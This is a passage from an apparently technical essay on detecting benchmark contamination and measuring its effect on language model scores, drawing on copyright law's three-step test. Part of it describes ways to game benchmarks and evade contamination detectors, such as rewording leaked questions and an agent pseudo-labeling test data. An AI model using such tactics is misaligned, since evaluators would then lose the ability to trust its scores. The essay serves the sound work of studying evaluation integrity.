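The reference model is the best of these for judging a benchmark answer, because the evaluator wants to know how this model would have answered without the leak. Human answers are a reasonable substitute if the evaluator compares answers to the same task and first excludes people who copied one another.

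Other companies' models can produce any number of answers cheaply, but they may not be independent authors, because they may have trained on the same leaked solutions. In one image competition, the agent Malena labeled the test images with its own predictions and then trained on them, both when it ran on GLM 5.2 and when it ran on Kimi K3, two models from different companies. None of the runs with the other agent designs in that comparison used this uncommon technique. Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent convergence, but both models could have learned the technique from the same Kaggle discussions.

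## Evidence from the model when the training data is hidden

Evaluators of commercial models rarely have the training data or a reference model. They can still test how a model handles the benchmark's text and infer whether the training data included that text. Most methods for this need the probability the model assigns to each token. Open models provide these probabilities, but many companies withhold them, so some methods use only the text the model generates.

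### Loss, Min-K% and zlib scores

The simplest membership inference methods measure how well a model predicts a text. At each point, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If p_i is the probability it gave to the token that did come i-th, a text of N tokens has

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p_i

Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests exposure. But easy texts have a low loss too.

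Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K%, which uses only the tokens that the model predicted worst. They reasoned that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model thought very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer:

Min-K% score = average of log p_i over the k% of tokens with the lowest p_i

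A score closer to zero points to exposure. The researchers set k to 20 after trying five values on one model.

The zlib score corrects for easy text. Zlib is a common compression program, and it shrinks repetitive text more than varied text:

zlib score = loss / (compressed size / original size)

A low score means that the model predicts the text better than its repetitiveness would explain.

The table applies all three scores to invented texts of five tokens each. With k at 20, Min-K% uses only the least likely token.

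| Text | Token probabilities | Loss | Min-K% | Compressed to | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen, with one surprising word | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.71 | −3.00 | 60% | 1.18 |
| Unseen and repetitive | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.36 | 20% | 1.52 |
| Seen in training | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.70 | −0.92 | 60% | 1.17 |

Loss and Min-K% both rank the repetitive text as the most suspicious. Loss hardly separates the other two texts, while Min-K% clears the one with the surprising word. Zlib clears the repetitive text but hardly separates the other two. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Min-K% makes the same error with real texts, where it tends to flag unseen ones made up of common words.

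Shi and colleagues compared the methods on WikiMIA, their test set of 394 older Wikipedia articles about events and 394 articles from 2023 onwards. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for loss and 0.65 for zlib. The methods worked better on longer texts, which is a disadvantage when checking short benchmark questions.

The unseen articles in WikiMIA are all newer than the seen ones, so a method might partly be detecting their age. Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026), which describes a newer detector, uses it for one of its two tests.

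### The published order of the questions

The order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that never saw the file should predict the questions about equally well in any order. Training on the file may make a model better at predicting them in the published order, because it has learned which question follows which.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, built a test on this. They join the questions into one long text and calculate the probability that the model gives to it, then do the same for m random shuffles:

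p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

If the model assigns a higher probability to 2 of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.03. An arbitrary order is evidence of copying, like the invented subscribers in Rural's phone directory, because nobody would arrive at it independently. If the benchmark's makers shuffled the questions at random before release, the order works like a random marker and the test has a known false positive rate.

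With m shuffles, this version cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. The researchers therefore developed a faster version, which splits the file into groups of neighbouring questions, usually 50 groups, and compares the published order with the average of the shuffles within each group. A t-test then tests whether the published order does better across the groups.

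Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch to see how many copies of a test set must be in the training data for the test to detect it. They included ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. The faster version of the test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10^-10, but none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, the test became reliable at about four copies.

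The researchers then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. Mistral-7B had a p-value of 0.001 on ARC-Easy, but they considered this borderline because they had run so many tests. These results do not rule out contamination, since a model trained on the questions in another order, or one at a time from blog posts, would not assign a higher probability to the published order.

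The test can also wrongly flag a clean model if the order is not arbitrary. Some files number their questions or put near-duplicates side by side, and any model may predict such a file better in its original order. Rural's alphabetical order would likewise have been useless as evidence of copying, because any directory would use it. Oren and colleagues checked for this problem by running the test on models that could not have seen the benchmarks. They dropped 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test had flagged one of these models on them.

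*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports much more contamination. Its order test on multilingual benchmarks flagged every model except the base version of Gemma, even with a strict cutoff of 0.001. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQUAD, has several questions about each paragraph. If the file keeps these together, a clean model could also predict the published order better than a shuffled one. But then the test should probably have flagged base Gemma too.

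### Original and reworded questions

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, compare a model's confidence on each question with its confidence on a reworded version:

1. A language model rewords every question.
2. The model under test answers both versions.
3. The researchers show the model each question with its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and record the probability it gives to "Yes".
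4. For each question, they subtract the probability for the reworded version from the probability for the original. The result is the difference d.
5. They test whether the average difference is above zero.

The last step is a paired t-test, which uses

t = average of d / (s / √n)

where n is the number of questions and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If 400 questions have an average difference of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then t = 0.02 / (0.2 / 20) = 2. The p-value is about 0.02, so PaCoST would call the benchmark contaminated although the model's confidence differs by only two percentage points.

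PaCoST can detect a leak that the order test would probably miss, in which a model is trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. Zhang, Lin and Wan trained Llama 2 and Mistral this way on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. PaCoST gave p-values of 0.00000006 and 0.0002 for those questions, and 0.92 and 0.75 for 400 questions left out of the training. Before the training, every p-value was at least 0.12.

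They then tested ten public models on six benchmarks. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, whereas chance alone would produce about three. The researchers conclude that almost all the models and benchmarks are suspect. But a reworded question may be slightly clumsier or harder than the original, which would lower a clean model's confidence too. They had people check the rewording, and one of the ten models showed no significant difference on any benchmark, so rewording does not always have this effect. However, they had no model known to be clean on these six benchmarks, so we can't tell how many of the 24 results come from leaks.

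### Renamed code

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to code. A language model writes ten variants of a program with different function and variable names, and may also replace the example tests in the problem description. The detector then calculates the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of the original and each variant, and flags the original only if its perplexity is the lowest. In one example, a function for planning shipments had a perplexity of 1.71, while its variants ranged from 2.03 to 2.76.

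When probabilities are not available, the detector gives the model the first part of the original and of each variant, then compares each continuation the model writes with the real one. It flags the original if the model's continuation of it shares a larger proportion of its 7-grams with the real code than the continuation of any variant does. Both forms of the detector depend on names, which JPlag discards although they can be good evidence of copying.

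To test the detector, the researchers trained models on half of a set of programming problems from the APPS benchmark. Guessing whether a model had seen a problem would be right 50% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, the version of the detector that uses the model's probabilities was right 75% of the time after one pass through the training data and 91% after five. The version that uses only the model's output was right 55% of the time after one pass and 82% after five.

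These figures are probably too favourable. Before the training, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original version already had the lowest perplexity. They wanted to exclude problems the models had seen before, but the filter also removed every clean problem that the detector would have wrongly flagged. The detector flags 70% of APPS for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, so the filter probably removed most of that benchmark.

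The results on other benchmarks also suggest a high false positive rate. The output-only version flagged 50% of BigCodeBench for Code Llama, which came out in August 2023, ten months before the benchmark. The benchmark can't have been in Code Llama's training data, though some older code that its makers reused may have been. A more likely explanation for many of these flags is that the original names are more natural than the replacements. In the shipping example, one variant changed `shipWithinDays(weights, D)` to `getMinimumDaysForShipping(cargo_weights, num_days)`.

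### Whether related context helps

People usually find an unfamiliar kind of exam question easier after reading a few examples, while someone who has practised on hundreds gains little from one more. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, use a similar effect in their detector, CoDeC. They put another item from the same dataset in front of each item x and measure how the model's predictions change:

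Δ(x) = average log-probability of x's tokens with the context − average without it

CoDeC score = share of items for which Δ(x) is below zero

In one example, Pythia, which had not trained on GSM8K, predicted most of a GSM8K question about boys and girls in a class better when a question about ticket prices came before it. But when the researchers put one physics abstract from Pythia's training data in front of another, the probabilities of nearly all the second abstract's tokens fell. They suggest that the added context gave the model no new information and disrupted its recall of the memorised text.

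CoDeC had an AUC of 0.999 for separating datasets seen in training from unseen ones across 13 models, compared with 0.896 for zlib, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for loss. Seen datasets nearly always scored above 80% on CoDeC, and unseen ones nearly always scored below 60%. The researchers call scores between 60% and 80% ambiguous and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, because a very varied dataset can score fairly high even if the model never trained on it.

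A high CoDeC score does not prove that the test items leaked. When Zawalski and colleagues trained Pythia on MMLU questions, the score also became very high for MMLU questions that the model had not seen. CoDeC therefore can't distinguish what Qin and colleagues call benchleaking from benchmaxxing. Zawalski and colleagues see this as an advantage, because familiarity with the style of a test can also make a benchmark result misleading, but it is a serious limitation for someone trying to establish copying.

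CoDeC also fails completely on some models. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 99% on every dataset, even when the context was identical to the item. Its developers had tuned it so heavily for chat and reasoning that it kept predicting the end of the text and the start of a dialogue. Larger models tended to score lower. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to better generalisation, but the method might also be less sensitive to memorisation in large models.

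### Detecting leaks from output alone

CoDeC needs token probabilities, but the method that Lau and colleagues developed needs only the token that the model writes next. They give the model the real text up to position j and ask for the next token, once with related context and once without:

δ_j = [correct with context] − [correct without context]

Each bracket is 1 if the model wrote the real token and 0 if it did not. So δ_j is 1 if the context helped, −1 if it hurt and 0 if it made no difference. Adding these values over the set W of tested positions gives

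Δ = Σ δ_j, for j in W

The contamination score is the share of changes that are for the worse. In a patent from Pythia's training data, context helped with 2 tokens and hurt with 11, for a score of 11/13, or 85%. In a patent from 2025, it helped with 10 and hurt with 1, for a score of 1/11, or 9%.

The context for each document consists of excerpts from the three most similar documents in the same dataset. It changes the prediction for only about 10% of tokens, so testing every token would waste most of the queries. The audit therefore tests just 16 tokens per document, chosen where the preceding words also occur in the context, because the context is more likely to affect the prediction there. Auditing 100 documents takes at most 100 × 16 × 2 = 3,200 queries.

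On 11 open base models, this method separated whole datasets almost as well as CoDeC, with an AUC of 0.952 against 0.961, so losing access to the probabilities made little difference. The method is much weaker on single documents, with an AUC of 0.780. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught only 17.3% of the seen documents, so it can't reliably show whether a particular benchmark item leaked.

The method also failed on commercial models. Lau and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, for no more than $133 in total. The two Claude models usually answered like an assistant instead of continuing the text, even though the researchers had started the reply for them. This happened in about 93% of replies without context, so the researchers did not interpret the scores. Some companies have also stopped letting users start the reply in newer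 models.

The other three models continued the text properly, but older texts did not score clearly higher than texts from 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 58% on Wikipedia articles and 48% on recent Reddit posts. It almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so the small gap suggests that the audit was insensitive. MMLU scored no higher than the recent texts on any of the five models, but that is not good evidence that they were never trained on it. A strong model may predict a familiar benchmark so well without context that very few predictions can change.

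Detectors can also fail on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detectors on contaminated reasoning models and found that most did little better than guessing.

### Newer clean data

Lau and colleagues' unseen datasets were all newer than the seen ones. To test how much this mattered, they trained a simple classifier on the words and character sequences in the documents, without using a language model's predictions. It separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.718, which was better than loss or Min-K% had done.

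The researchers then removed the link between age and exposure. They collected 16 datasets that 14 models had not seen, and fine-tuned each model on random selections of them. This produced 56 versions of the models, and the seen and unseen datasets differed only by chance:

| Method | AUC with newer unseen data | AUC with random exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| Min-K% | 0.599 | 0.879 |
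| Zlib | 0.759 | 0.550 |
| CoDeC | 0.961 | 0.951 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.952 | 0.858 |

Zlib's performance fell almost to chance, so part of its earlier success probably came from differences between older and newer datasets. Loss and Min-K% improved, but fine-tuning on a few datasets leaves a much stronger trace than ordinary pre-training, so the two columns are not directly comparable. In the random experiment, simply counting how many of a document's first 32 tokens the model predicted correctly gave an AUC of 0.935, better than the researchers' own method.

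A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that the method responds to exposure. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Pythia model on GSM8K but not MBPP, the score was 53% for GSM8K and 7% for MBPP. When they trained it on MBPP instead, the score was 7% for GSM8K and 64% for MBPP. The texts were the same both times, so differences between the datasets cannot explain the reversal. But the model went through the data four times, and a benchmark in a large pre-training collection may affect the score much less.

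### Filtering without naming the elements

Zlib and the context comparisons work partly like a legal filter, because they discount text that a model could predict without having seen it. For example, a court would remove the conventional Python line `if __name__ == "__main__":` as accepted practice. A model can usually complete that line after the first few characters, which lowers the loss and makes the file look more familiar. In Lau and colleagues' method, the model would probably predict those tokens correctly both with and without context, so they would add nothing to the score.

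CoDeC works similarly, because adding context can barely raise the probability of a token that is already nearly certain. Zlib is a cruder filter, since it discounts repetition within a text but not a convention that appears once in each of a million files.

A court has to say what it is removing and why. In *Altai*, Walker explained that the operating system determined the list of services and that the organisational charts were too simple to count. Computer Associates could then dispute each reason. The zlib score is a single number that doesn't show which parts of a text the correction discounted. Lau and colleagues can show which predictions changed, but when a prediction stayed correct, they can't tell whether the token was standard or the model had memorised it too well for the context to matter.

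This can hide a leak, because a model that has memorised a distinctive gold solution perfectly may predict every token correctly with or without context, and the method will then treat the solution like standard code. Ebel could avoid this mistake with Gates's constants because he knew which elements he was filtering out and could still count them as evidence of copying.

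## Whether a leak raised the score

An evaluator who has proved that a benchmark leaked still doesn't know how much the leak raised a model's score. If a leak affects only the leaked items, then on a benchmark of n items

gain = (1/n) × Σ [P(solves the item after seeing it) − P(solves it without seeing it)], summed over the leaked items

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 items leaked and the model would have solved 80% of those 50 without the leak. Even perfect recall would then add only ten correct answers, or 2 percentage points. Evaluators can measure the model's accuracy on the leaked items by running it, but they have to estimate what its accuracy would have been without the leak unless they have an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on those items.

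### Contamination as a score that doesn't generalise

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) proposes defining contamination by its effect. A model is contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its score on a comparable "reference benchmark" would predict, regardless of what was in its training data. The definition therefore also covers overfitting during model selection.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what a bad result means:

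| Reference benchmark | What an unexpectedly low score on it suggests |
|---|---|
| The same questions, reworded | The model depends on the exact wording |
| New questions of the same kind | The model knows these questions better than others like them |
| A different benchmark for the same skill | The model's skill is partly specific to this benchmark |

The researchers consider dependence on the wording the most serious kind and benchmark-specific skill the least.

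Their test, also called ConStat, works as follows:

1. Run a set of reference models on both the original benchmark D and the reference benchmark R. The researchers used 20 models from well-known developers and added an imaginary one that guesses at random.
2. Sort the scores on each benchmark and pair them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on.
3. Fit a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. H converts a score on R into the score that a model of the same rank would get on D.
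4. Calculate how far the suspect model M exceeds this prediction: δ = score of M on D − H(score of M on R).
5. Recalculate δ many times on random resamples of the reference models and questions, to see how much it varies by chance.

Here is an example with invented scores on a benchmark with four options per question:

| Model | New questions | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
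| Reference A | 40% | 46% |
| Reference B | 50% | 56% |
| Reference C | 60% | 66% |
| Reference D | 70% | 75% |
| Reference E | 80% | 84% |
| Suspect X | 60% | 78% |
| Suspect Y | 70% | 76% |

Suspect Y does 6 points worse on the new questions, but the reference models do 4 to 6 points worse too, so the new questions are probably just harder. The curve predicts 75% for Y on the original benchmark, and δ is only 1 point. For X it predicts 66%, so δ is 12 points. Without the reference models, an evaluator might have blamed a leak for X's whole 18-point gap.

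To get a p-value, ConStat assumes that the resampled values vary around the estimate about as much as the estimate varies around the true δ. If X's true δ were zero, the estimate of 12 would be 12 points too high. The p-value is therefore the share of resampled values at least 12 points above the estimate, meaning 24 or higher. If 4 of 1,000 are that high, p is 0.004. For Y, the cutoff is 2 points, and if 380 of 1,000 values reach it, p is 0.38.

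### What ConStat found in 2024

Dekoninck and colleagues first tried the test on 61 small models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. With new questions as the reference, it detected 60 of the 61. With reworded questions, it detected 41 of the 46 trained on the original wording. Each model was trained on only half of a benchmark, so the researchers could also compare ConStat's estimates with the actual gap between the two halves. The estimates were close (r² = 0.94).

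They then tested public models. None of the reference models did significantly worse than expected on reworded questions, but several did on new ones. Mistral-7B scored 8.3 points more on GSM8K than expected from its result on new questions, and Llama-3-70B scored 6.6 points more on ARC, a science test. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, each scored about 9 points more than expected on GSM8K. These models are long out of date, but the method does not depend on them.

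The definition can mislead. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 36.4 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the format is responsible, because models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA. By their definition, Phi-2 has the mildest kind of contamination even if it never saw a GSM8K question.

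ConStat can also underestimate a leak's effect if the reference models were trained on the same questions, because the curve will then predict an inflated score for every model. The researchers tested each reference model against the others and removed Mistral-7B, but that test can't reveal a leak that helped all of them equally.

### LeakScale's deliberate leaks

Singh could measure the effect of exposure directly in *LeakScale* because he created the leak himself, by training only one adapter in each pair on a task's private fact. Half of the tasks involved SQL queries and half involved short Python programs. Before the experiment, he ran all four options for every task through hidden tests and kept only tasks where exactly one option passed them all. The models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered every task 16 times.

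The estimated effect is

τ = average over all tasks of (accuracy of the exposed adapter − accuracy of the unexposed adapter)

Both accuracies in each pair come from the same task, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. Singh also reworded the tasks, and separately renamed the database columns or data fields, without any further training:

| Model and tasks | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when renamed |
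|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | +3.22 | +3.21 | +3.28 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | +7.20 | +7.50 | +2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | +10.66 | +10.31 | +5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | +4.26 | +4.09 | +4.51 |

Rewording the tasks removed almost none of the gain from the leak. The leak had added more than 10 points to Gemma's score on the SQL tasks, but its scores on the original and reworded versions differed by only about a third of a point. This is less surprising because the reworded tasks kept the code that linked each task to its private fact. Still, it means that a model can pass a rewording test even when a leak has raised its score.

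The sizes of these gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks, because Singh's unexposed adapters could only guess, and a model that already solves most of a benchmark has less to gain. Singh also trained only one pair of adapters for each row of the table, so his margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

A leak's effect on scores can also change with later training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, trained pairs of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. One model in each pair also got five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions early on. Its scores jumped, but its advantage had almost disappeared by the end of this training. The researchers then gave both models the same clean post-training, the stage that prepares a model for use. The contaminated model again scored higher, by more than 2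 points in nearly every case. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore have concluded that the leak was harmless.

When the post-training was ordinary fine-tuning, contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on HumanEval and GSMPlus, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that the models had learned something general. HumanEval is the better evidence because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, and remembering the originals could help a model answer them.

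### Familiar problems and fresh variants

Evaluators can write new test items when a model is already trained and they can't create the leak themselves. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes GSM1k, 1,205 new questions that people wrote to match GSM8K. When annotators saw one new question among four old ones, they picked it out 21.83% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new questions, but the strongest models showed little difference.

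Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeRA*, automated this work. A language model turns each problem into a template with blanks, a program that fills the blanks with suitable values, and a program that calculates the answer. "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob", for example, becomes a problem about any two people and any suitable numbers. The answer program must give the known answer when the original numbers go back in. The researchers compared 16 models on the original problems and the new variants:

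| Benchmark | Original problems | New variants | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

AIME is a US school competition whose problems circulate widely. Beyond-AIME is at least as hard but much less widely used, so it helps show whether rewriting itself makes hard problems harder. Rewriting hardly changed scores on Beyond-AIME. The drop in AIME scores was twice as large for the 2024 competition as for the 2025 one, which had had less time to spread. Both results are what one would expect if the models were familiar with the AIME problems.

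The size of the effect is less certain than the researchers' margin of error suggests. Their interval for AIME 2024, 11.4 to 17.0 points, covers variation between models but not between problems, and there are only 30 problems. If a few of those happened to use unusually convenient numbers, their variants would be harder for all 16 models. When two other language models wrote variants, the 2024 scores again fell about twice as far, but these variants were based on the same problems. Cheng, Liu and colleagues suggest a better check, which is to make variants of problems published after all the models were trained and confirm that scores do not fall, as they should not.

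### When harder items look like a leak

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, found a clear case of this problem in the ConStat study's data. On HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the most plausible ending for a passage, clean Llama 2 models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions, a drop as large as that of models deliberately trained on the test. Rewording the misleading endings had made the questions harder for all models. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract a clean model's drop from the suspect model's drop.

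Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 coding tasks and then on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The researchers think the models may have overfitted to the original tasks, but the altered tasks may be harder, and the study had no clean model for comparison. Kimi's drop was only 2.5 points larger than DeepSeek's, so there is little sign that either model depended much more on the original tasks than the other.

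Altered questions can also be ambiguous. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, added supposedly irrelevant details to school mathematics problems and found that models' scores fell sharply. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a new run from March 2026 with GPT-4o and two Claude models. The large drop reappeared, but it was far smaller without the questions in which the extra detail might reasonably have changed the answer.

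When researchers compare old questions with newer ones, whether a gap appears can depend on how they write the questions, even if the sources are the same age. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) made two kinds of question from dated mathematics and physics papers. When models had to fill in words missing from the abstracts, they usually did worse on papers published after their training ended. On questions that a language model had written from the papers' theorems, they did about 2 points better on the newer papers. The researchers warn that the absence of a drop does not show that the source was missing from the training data.

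Evaluators who can't find a clean model of similar ability can at least match items by difficulty. *Excess Separability* proposes taking models that predate the benchmark and estimating each item's difficulty from the share of them that solve it. The evaluator then compares suspicious and unsuspicious items that those models solved equally often.

### Trivial copying

Courts disregard copying that is too slight to matter, which lawyers call de minimis copying. In *Altai*, Walker disregarded the few protected parameter lists and macros that the two programs shared. An evaluator can apply the same idea to a benchmark. One leaked item among 1,000 can add at most 0.1 points to the score, assuming it doesn't help with the others, and few decisions depend on a difference that small.

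A court considers how important the copied part was to the earlier work, while an evaluator considers how much the leaked part raised the model's score. A single name such as `edit_only`, from OpenAI's audit, would be trivial in most copyright cases, but a model could fail the hidden tests because it didn't know that name.

Whether a leak is trivial also depends on how people use the score. Someone who only wants to know which model is best can ignore a leak that raised every score equally. Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks, once with the original questions and once with reworded ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They conclude that contamination inflates scores but is mostly uniform. However, their method can't detect a uniform leak, so they would have seen the same result with hardly any contamination. They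 do show that rewording made little difference to the ranking of these fairly old models.

In other comparisons, models' ranks changed much more. GLM-4.6 tied for fourth of 16 on the original AIME 2024 problems but came twelfth on the *VeRA* variants. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) ranked models on 208 forecasting questions and then on 94 whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.532, and Claude Opus fell from second to ninth. Some of this change is probably due to chance, since 94 questions are not many for separating models of similar ability.

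### Whether evaluators need to prove copying

There is a good argument that an evaluator needs to know only how a leak affected the score. A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well it will fix new bugs. If the score predicts that, the source of the model's answers to the old bugs doesn't matter, and if it doesn't, it misleads the company even if nobody copied anything. Dekoninck and colleagues add that models train on so much of the internet that almost any task will resemble something in their training data, which makes it hard to say what counts as a leak.

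The ConStat paper also argues that its test is hard to cheat. A developer can reword leaked questions to get past a detector that looks for copies, but getting past ConStat would require a real improvement that generalises. This holds only if the developer can't predict the reference benchmark. As Xiao and Cheng point out, a developer could also train on reworded or newly generated questions, and scores on both benchmarks would then rise. Keeping the reference benchmark secret would make this harder.

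Still, an average can hide a few memorised items. Xiao and Cheng estimate that their method can reliably detect effects of 3.4 to 5.0 points on sets of 659 to 1,032 questions. A leak could therefore account for roughly 30 to 50 of a model's correct answers without producing a clear signal. The effect may also fall mainly on the hardest tasks, which often matter most. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the success rates of the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified after excluding tasks it considered contaminated. The rates fell by at most 11.8% overall, but by less than 10% on bugs that would take a person under an hour to fix and by more than 20% on those that would take one to four hours. Excluding tasks can change the difficulty of the remainder, so these figures are not clean estimates of the effect.

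Comparable new items may also be unavailable. VeRA's method needs a program that can calculate the answer, so it doesn't work for proofs or most conceptual questions. A new SWE-bench item needs a real bug, a fix and reliable tests, and someone has to establish that it is about as difficult as the old ones.

Averages don't help when a decision depends on one task. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a model can carry out a particular cyberattack without having seen a description of it. The team could reword the task and see whether the model still succeeds, but models often fail reworded tasks for reasons other than memorisation. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that even when models were most confident, they lost 18.5% of their correct answers after a change that preserved the meaning. If a model that had only memorised the answer would always fail the reworded task, it would be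 about 5.4 times as likely to fail as a model that hadn't. One failure would then raise a 10% starting probability of memorisation to only about 38%. The 5.4 ratio could be higher, because some of the lost answers may have been memorised.

Comparing a task's actual difficulty with its predicted difficulty isn't decisive either. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) makes this comparison for `django__django-11451`, the login task from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 example. Agents solved it 71.8% of the time, which made it 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted. A leak could explain that, but so could an error in the prediction, and the fix only adds a short check. An evaluator judging this one answer would learn more by comparing the model's code with the gold patch line by line and asking why each shared line is there.

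## Applying the three-step test to benchmark answers

The three-step test is one way to make that kind of line-by-line comparison. An evaluator would describe the gold solution at several levels of abstraction, set aside what anyone might have written, and compare the rest with the model's answer. In court, people do all of this by judgement. Some researchers have tried to compute legal similarity instead, and their attempts show which parts are hard to automate.

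### Attempts to compute legal similarity

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, measure how much the earlier work shortens the description of the later one. The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can that outputs the defendant's work, and this program may read the plaintiff's work as it runs. The defendant writes the shortest program that outputs the same thing without the protected parts of the plaintiff's work. Both programs may also read, at no cost, any background material that the two sides agree is unprotected. The score is

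derivation similarity = cost of the defendant's program − cost of the plaintiff's program

where a program's cost is its length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The running-time term discourages a party from submitting a tiny program that tries every possible text until it hits the right one.

Suppose the disputed work is a 30-line function. The defendant's program might need 2,000 bits to write it out, while the plaintiff's needs 150 to copy the original and change a few names, which gives a score of 1,850. For the one-line function that returns the second-largest number, the background would include the task description and a Python manual. The defendant's program might need 60 bits and the plaintiff's 40, so the score would be only 20 even if the two lines were identical. Ordinary text comparison can't distinguish these cases because both pairs would match almost completely.

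No general method can find the shortest program, so Scheffler and colleagues rely on the two sides competing to find a short one. A benchmark has no opposing sides, but an evaluator could estimate both description lengths with a language model, because a model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. The evaluator would measure the answer's length in bits once with the gold solution in the prompt and once without. This would require a reference model that had not memorised the gold solution, since a model that had would encode the answer in few bits both times.

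The researchers worked through six past cases by hand, including *Feist*, *Altai* and a dispute over a jewelled bee pin, and their measure agreed with the court every time. This is weak support, because the defendant won on the disputed point in all six, so a measure that always gave zero would also have agreed. For *Altai*, they also adopted the court's finding that the unfiltered parts were dissimilar, and assumed from it that the two programs would cost about the same. In *Feist*, they treated the four invented subscribers as unprotected, like the real ones, so the best evidence of copying added nothing to the score. That is reasonable for infringement, but an evaluator would want such evidence to raise the score.

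*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi et al., 2025) automates all three steps for images. A model that can read images, GPT-4o by default, breaks two pictures into elements such as composition, theme and colour. Another copy of the model removes generic or functional elements, and three more copies each score, from 0 to 1, how similar the remaining elements are. These three can revise their scores after reading one another's scores and reasons, for up to five rounds. A final judge then combines the results.

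The main test of CopyJudge used 4,000 pairs of images that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement, and CopyJudge gave the right verdict on 75.7% of the pairs. However, the scores of the simplest methods imply that only about 27% of the pairs counted as infringing, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 73% of the time. CopyJudge was right on more than 90% of a smaller set of cartoon characters and artworks, but the researchers had picked those images by hand as clear examples of each kind.

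They also tested what each part of the system contributed, using 200 of the rated pairs. GPT-4o alone was right 73.7% of the time, and adding the three steps raised this to 76.5%. Showing it some human-rated pairs instead of adding the steps also gave 76.5%. Results varied by roughly one or two points between runs, so the benefit of the legal test is uncertain. The experiment also measured agreement with people's impressions of similarity rather than with court rulings, and those people had not filtered anything.

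*The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, defines access and similarity as two games between a plaintiff and an AI developer. In the access game, the developer flips a coin to decide whether to train a model with or without the works that share protected expression with the plaintiff's. The plaintiff gets the model, her own work and the rest of the training data, and guesses whether the developer included those works. Her accusation carries weight if her method usually detects access and rarely reports it falsely. In the similarity game, she has only partial information about a work, such as a caption, and tries to reconstruct the work from the model. She succeeds if the result is close enough to the original.

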